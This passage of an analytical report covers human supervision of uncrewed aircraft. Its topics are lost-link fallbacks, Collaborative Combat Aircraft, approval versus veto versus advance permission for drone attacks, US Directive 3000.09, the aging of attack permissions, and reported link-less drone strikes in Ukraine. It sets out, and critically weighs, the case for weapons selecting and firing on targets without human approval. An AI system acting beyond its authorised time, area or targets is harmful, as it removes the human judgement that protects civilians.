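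| 10 seconds | Treats the link as lost and transmits a code that informs air traffic control | Telephones the controller and confirms the stored plan |
| Up to 5 minutes | Flies the stored route at its last agreed height | Tries to restore the link |
| 5 minutes | Heads for the airport in the stored plan | Tells the airport when to expect it |
| On arrival | Holds until an agreed time, then lands by itself | Asks the airport to keep the runway clear |
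| If it can't land | Goes to a second airport in the plan | Warns the second airport |

If the first delay were only one second, brief interruptions would repeatedly trigger the aeroplane's lost-link routine. But during a one-minute delay, the aeroplane might stay on a heading that the supervisor meant it to fly for only 20 seconds, perhaps to pass behind another aircraft. Each temporary instruction should therefore include a time for the aeroplane to return to its route.

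The stored plan also has to stay up to date. If the supervisor sends the aeroplane around a thunderstorm but the plan still contains the original route, losing the link could send the aeroplane back into the storm. It is better to update the plan and tell the controller every time the route changes than to let the aeroplane choose a new route. Letting it choose might also keep it out of the storm, but controllers would no longer know where it was going.

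Designers have to decide whether an aeroplane without a link on final approach should land or go around. If its own monitors detect no fault, landing is probably safer, because after a go-around it would have to fly another approach, possibly still without a link. If the monitors give different positions for the runway, the aeroplane should climb away and hold, since the link may return before it tries again.

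When the link returns, the supervisor should wait before taking over, because her screen may show old information for a few seconds and commands she sent during the interruption may still be queued. The aeroplane should discard those commands and keep following its plan until she has checked its position, height and fuel.

A fallback that suits one mission can be dangerous in another. Many drones climb and fly home when they lose their link. If a survey drone beside a power line did this, it would leave the sheltered space near the line and enter airspace where helicopters fly. Following the line to a landing spot might be safer. A delivery drone can't wait in the air for an hour on a small battery, and landing immediately might put it on a road. An air taxi needs a clear landing site that it can reach without help.

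Contingency software can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base automatically as it should have, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. If ten parcel aeroplanes depend on the same satellite, their stored plans should use different airports or landing times, in case the satellite fails and cuts off all of them.

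#### Is an hour without a link an hour without supervision?

If the regulator accepts that the parcel aeroplane can fly safely for an hour after losing its link, the company might argue that it needs no supervision at any other time either. A working link can hardly make the aeroplane less capable, the company could say, so if nobody has to be available when the link is down, there is no reason to pay someone to be available when it is up.

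The regulator approved the contingency behaviour for rare use. If a problem occurs once every 50 flight hours and the contingency behaviour works in 19 of 20 cases, each unsupervised hour carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a problem that the aircraft fails to handle. The total risk depends on how many hours are flown unsupervised.

| Flight time without a link | Serious outcomes caused |
|---|---|
| 1 hour in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million flight hours |
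| 1 hour in 1,000 | 1 per million flight hours |
| Every hour | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |

If the link is lost for one flight hour in 10,000, the fallback uses a tenth of the company's allowance of one serious outcome per million flight hours. If the company used the fallback all the time, the rate of serious outcomes would be a thousand times the allowance. With a good alert and a look every five minutes, the supervisor would reduce serious outcomes to about one per 136,000 flight hours, which is still above the allowance but much better than leaving the aeroplane unsupervised.

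Regulators already make a similar distinction for airliners. They allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes where they could be three hours from an airport on one engine, because engine failures are rare, but they still require both engines to be working at takeoff.

People still help the aircraft during the lost-link hour. The supervisor has telephoned the controller, who keeps other aircraft away, and the airport has cleared a runway. Controllers can do this for an occasional aeroplane, but not for every parcel flight every day. The supervisor had also been checking the weather and fuel until the link failed, so the plan was recent when the hour began.

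The company's argument would hold if the aeroplane met the accepted rate during ordinary flying hours, with nobody supervising and no special treatment from controllers. Showing this from records of lost links would be slow. If the company's 20 aeroplanes fly a total of 17,600 hours a year and lose their links for one hour in 10,000, they fly without a link for less than two hours a year.

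## Combat aircraft and the use of weapons

An armed drone can fly for an hour with nobody watching and still need a person's consent before it fires. Supervising the flight involves checking that the aircraft is where it should be and can stay in the air, while a person supervising the use of force has to decide whether a particular object is a lawful target and whether attacking it now would harm anyone else.

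The consequences of failure differ too. An air force loses only a drone when one crashes into the sea, so it may accept far more crashes than the parcel company could, but a mistaken attack may kill civilians. An aircraft that loses its link has to come down somewhere, which is why civil lost-link plans are so detailed. The fallback for weapons is simpler because the aircraft can always hold fire, although doing so may let an enemy aircraft shoot down a friendly one.

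The Mitchell Institute, a US think tank on air power, proposed giving drones three separate ratings from 1 to 5 in a 2022 concept published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. One rating covers flying and navigating, another covers mission tasks such as using sensors and weapons, and the third covers working with other aircraft. A drone could therefore have a 5 for flying and a 2 for its mission tasks. Pilots would be "on the loop" for the flying but would have to consent to any use of weapons.

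### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), to fly alongside crewed fighters, and wants at least 500 of them by 2032. It has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (the prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44). A CCA has no seat for a safety pilot like the ones who sat in the X-62A during its dogfights.

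In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot sent it broad tactical instructions and did not steer it, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Software on the drone interpreted the instructions in real time, flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, Stassis reports for Military Times.

Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software. An instruction like "patrol this area" leaves nearly everything to the software, while "turn west and climb" leaves very little. Nobody outside the programme can judge how much supervision the drone needed without knowing which kind of instruction the pilot sent and how often.

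Earlier flights tested parts of the same arrangement. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for the CCAs, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. A later test with the same aircraft types included simulated attacks on threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. A summary on Air Force Materiel Command's *air dominance combined test force* page emphasises that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. "Oversight" could mean that a person approved the shot or only that a person could have stopped it.

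#### From one drone to eight

Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter. It is unclear how many drones the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The October flight used only one drone.

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference that operators already face a "massive cognitive load". He warned that once the Air Force connects all the sensors, "we risk drowning people in the data". He wants making decisions to feel as simple to a pilot as using a phone, however complex the systems behind them. Cropsey gave no measurements, but a rough calculation supports his concern.

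Suppose each drone in a fight requests permission to fire every two minutes, and the pilot needs 20 seconds to judge each request.

| Drones | Share of the pilot's time spent on requests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 133% |

Supervising four drones would take the pilot close to the 70% mark at which performance tends to suffer, before she spent any time flying her own aircraft, and supervising eight would be impossible. The requests would also tend to arrive together, because all the drones may detect the same enemy formation at once. The eighth drone would then wait 140 seconds before she looked at its request. In that time, two jets closing at a combined 600 metres per second would cover 84 km between them.

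The pilot could save time by approving an attack on the whole formation, which takes one decision instead of eight. This works well if the enemy aircraft are flying together with no other aircraft nearby, but less well if an airliner is crossing behind them.

A simpler display would also save time, but it could weaken her judgement. If her screen shows only a red symbol labelled "hostile", she has no independent reason to doubt it and will approve the software's mistakes along with its correct identifications. To catch mistakes, she needs some of the evidence behind the symbol, such as the aircraft's radio replies or route, which takes longer to read.

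### Approval, veto and advance permission

Commanders can control an armed drone by approving each attack, by keeping the power to veto attacks, or by giving permission in advance for a set time and area. The choice matters most when the responsible person is busy or out of contact.

| Form of control | What the person does | What happens if the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Consents to a particular target | The drone holds fire |
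| Standing veto | Watches and can stop an attack that the software has chosen | The drone fires |
| Advance permission | Sets the kind of target, the area and the time limit beforehand | The drone may fire until the permission expires |

Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, five of them on the wrong target, and the operator is too busy to look at one proposal in five. When she looks, she always judges correctly. If the system attacks unless she vetoes, all 95 correct attacks go ahead, along with an average of one wrong one. If it needs her approval for each attack, no wrong attacks go ahead, but an average of 19 correct ones are also stopped.

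Whether the veto is worth the extra mistake depends on the targets. A veto makes sense for a ship defending itself, because missing 19 incoming missiles would be a disaster, but missing 19 parked lorries may only mean attacking them later.

If the link fails, the drone can no longer receive an order to stop, so the operator's veto becomes advance permission with no expiry. Designers can avoid this by making the drone hold fire unless it has recently received a signal that the operator is still connected. That signal shows only that the link works, so it doesn't help if the operator isn't watching.

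### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these choices is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. An autonomous weapon is also operator-supervised if an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator must therefore be able to notice and respond in time.

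Under the directive, a drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a specific group of targets that a pilot has selected, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. If the pilot instead approves attacks on any aircraft of a certain type, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

#### The limit on time and area

Testing and training must give commanders "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with their intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If the enemy jams its link to the operator, the weapon can't obtain that input, so it has to end the engagement.

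An attack is "complete" only when the missile reaches its target, so if that takes one minute, the drone must release the missile at least a minute before the time limit.

The 2012 version, also from the Department of Defense, limited only time. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the rewrite added the limit on area but softened another requirement. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but now must only "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is easier to defend, because testing cannot ensure that a weapon never fails, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

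Neither version gives a number of minutes or kilometres. The clause prevents a weapon from exceeding its commander's intentions, but does not itself require the commander to be cautious. A commander who intends a drone to search for targets over a whole province for six hours could comply, provided she also follows the law of war and her orders.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against certain attacks don't need the review if they target only objects, such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it either, so a CCA that attacks only targets a pilot has selected could avoid it. The same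 drone would need approval if the Air Force added a mode in which software selected aircraft to attack.

#### Revisions in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy. The order also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That requirement is compatible with either tighter or looser time limits.

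Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write much of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out requirements meant to define it. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would bind the military only if it became law.

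The draft's effect depends largely on whether "allow" means that an operator must be able to stop the weapon throughout an attack, or only that the weapon must have a stop control that works when the link does. The first reading would rule out most attacks without a link. The second would change little for a jammed drone, though a fixed expiry could still end the attack because the weapon can apply it without receiving a signal.

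### How permission ages

Suppose a commander sees live pictures of a rocket launcher parked in a field, with no civilians within 2 km. She permits a drone to attack any rocket launcher within that 2 km radius. A car travelling at 60 km/h from just outside that area could reach the launcher two minutes later.

Assume that launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average, and that a civilian vehicle enters the circle every 20 minutes on average and stays there. If the two changes are independent and equally likely at every moment, the chance that neither has happened after t minutes is

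e^(−t/30) × e^(−t/20) = e^(−t/12)

| Age of the picture | Launcher still there | No civilian vehicle has arrived | Neither has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 5 minutes | 85% | 78% | 66% |
| 20 minutes | 51% | 37% | 19% |
| 60 minutes | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |

If a drone starts 300 km away and flies at 900 km/h, the commander's picture of the scene is already 20 minutes old when the drone arrives. By then, there is less than one chance in five that the scene is still as she saw it. The time should therefore be counted from when she last saw the scene.

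A change doesn't always make the attack wrong. The civilian vehicle might be far enough from the launcher, and the drone might recognise it as civilian. But recognition errors matter more as the picture gets older. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of launchers, mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers, and attacks everything it identifies as a launcher. The expected results over 1,000 such missions would be as follows.

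| Age of the picture when the drone arrives | Launchers attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 919 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 488 | 20 |
| 60 minutes | 129 | 60 |

The software is equally accurate in all three cases, but after an hour nearly one attack in three hits a civilian vehicle, because most of the launchers have left and civilians have kept arriving. A test that measures only how well the software recognises vehicles would not show this.

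If the commander wants at least a 90% chance that nothing has changed, her permission should expire after about 76 seconds. Over open sea, where such a change might happen once in ten hours, her permission could last 63 minutes by the same standard. The same time limit for every mission would be too long for the field or needlessly short for the sea.

The limit on area can also fail without warning. If the drone's estimated position drifts by 1 metre per second, as the parcel aeroplane's did, its circle is 1.2 km out of place after 20 minutes. After 67 minutes it no longer overlaps the real one. Jamming that cuts the link may also block satellite navigation, so this drift is most likely when nobody can correct it. An onboard clock is much easier to protect, which is a good reason to keep the time limit short even when the area looks safe.

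### The case for firing without approval

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the enemy won't leave time for human approval. In air combat, the side that fires first often wins, and a defence against missiles may have only seconds to respond. If the operator is remote, the delay on the link uses up some of that time. A side that waits for a person to approve may lose to one that doesn't.

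The Pentagon has begun to accept part of this argument. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present.

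The other part of the case is that communication links may be unavailable in combat. The Mitchell Institute argues that an enemy that could jam signals would make today's remotely piloted aircraft useless. When these aircraft lose their link, they fly a fixed pattern until fuel runs low and then go home. The air force may also choose to keep the link silent. FlightGlobal notes that the F-22 strictly limits its radio transmissions to stay hidden, which has made it hard to connect even to other crewed aircraft. A pilot who has to transmit before every shot could reveal her position.

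These are strong reasons to let a drone fly without a link, but weaker reasons to let it choose targets, because a drone that loses contact can still go home without firing. The Mitchell Institute cited jamming to argue for more autonomy, but still favored requiring human consent for weapons use. To justify letting drones fire without a link, an air force has to show that the attacks it would otherwise lose are worth the extra mistakes.

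That case is much stronger for defending a ship against missiles than for striking a parked launcher. The ship's crew can't wait, and the missiles they shoot at have nobody inside. A commander can usually choose when to strike a launcher.

People can also approve attacks quickly when they share the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation against Iran, with help from AI. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure doesn't show how carefully anyone examined each target, so it is weak evidence that the approvals were meaningful.

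### Objections from law and target recognition

Humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directive requires operators to follow the law of war.

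Critics of advance permission argue that nobody can make these judgements for a scene that doesn't exist yet. The commander in the example decided that an attack on the launcher would be proportionate with no civilians nearby, but she made no decision about an attack with a bus parked next to it. She also can't call the attack off if she can't see the bus or contact the drone.

Supporters reply that armies have always attacked without seeing the target at the moment of impact. Crews can't recall artillery shells or some homing missiles after firing them. In their view, giving permission to attack within a limited area and time is also a human decision, and the person who gives it remains responsible.

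That reply works for short delays. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and the scene in the example has an 8% chance of changing in that time, but a drone may search for an hour. The shell also lands near a place that somebody chose, whereas the drone selects its target when it gets there. The law doesn't specify how old a judgement may be, so it is better to ask whether the commander had good reason to expect the scene to stay the same until the attack.

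Responsibility is harder to assign when the software makes the mistake. Homeland Security News Wire lists the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it as potentially responsible. A record of who gave permission, for what area and time, and based on which picture would make the commander's responsibility easier to judge, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for software that mistook a bus for a launcher.

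Unreliable recognition is a more practical objection. The 2% error rate in the example would come from tests and apply only if the battlefield resembled them. An enemy, unlike fog, will deliberately try to fool the camera. He can hide launchers under ordinary lorry covers, build decoys or interfere with sensors, and he will repeat whatever works. If every drone runs the same software, a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

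To address this, the directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram AI-based weapons quickly, and further tests after changes. In a war, rapid reprogramming and retesting would conflict, because the enemy's trick would still work while an update was being tested. Shorter permissions and closer supervision could reduce the risk until the tests are finished.

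People also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or rushed, so software that made fewer mistakes could reduce civilian deaths. Showing that software makes fewer mistakes requires comparing it with people under combat conditions, including deliberate deception, and not only on clear photographs. The comparison also has to count mistakes that affect many drones at once.

### Attacks without a link in Ukraine

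Reports from the war in Ukraine suggest that drones may already be attacking without a link to a human operator. Homeland Security News Wire describes two cases from 2026, neither of which is well confirmed.

A report on 10 June claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to find and attack targets once the drones were out of contact, and that the drones had killed Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who may well know how the drones worked but has an interest in making such technology look effective. Flight logs, onboard video and the orders given before take-off would show whether the software selected the targets or followed ones a person had already chosen.

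In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras in it but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Their conclusion is based on physical evidence, though that evidence comes from one side in the war.

A missing antenna would suggest that nobody was controlling the drone by radio when it hit, but it wouldn't show that the software selected those people as targets. The antenna could have broken off in the crash, or an operator could have steered the drone through an optical fibre, as both sides often do. The drone might also have flown to stored coordinates, using its cameras only to navigate. Evidence from the chip's software would be much more useful than a missing antenna.

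Losing a link also matters less if a person chose the target just before. If a pilot locks a drone onto a tank 400 metres away and jamming then cuts the link, the drone, flying at 20 metres per second, reaches the tank 20 seconds after she chose it. The directive would class this as semi-autonomous if the drone attacked only that tank. A drone that searches for its own targets for half an hour needs much stronger justification, although a news report would describe both as attacks without a link.

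### The UN talks

Governments discuss limits on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, which CNAS (2021) used as a reference for its proposals on human judgement. The principles confirm that humanitarian law applies and that people remain responsible, but they don't limit how long a weapon may operate by itself.

Later proposals address duration. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on how long, over what area and on what scale autonomous weapons may operate. The 2023 report of the expert group at the UN talks said states should set similar limits when necessary. Neither text gives a number of minutes, and the group's report is not binding.

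The group was then asked to develop elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so any government, including one developing these weapons, can block a text. A requirement that every permission expire might be easier to agree on than a common time limit. It would also suit different missions better, provided commanders had to justify the length they chose by how quickly the scene could change.
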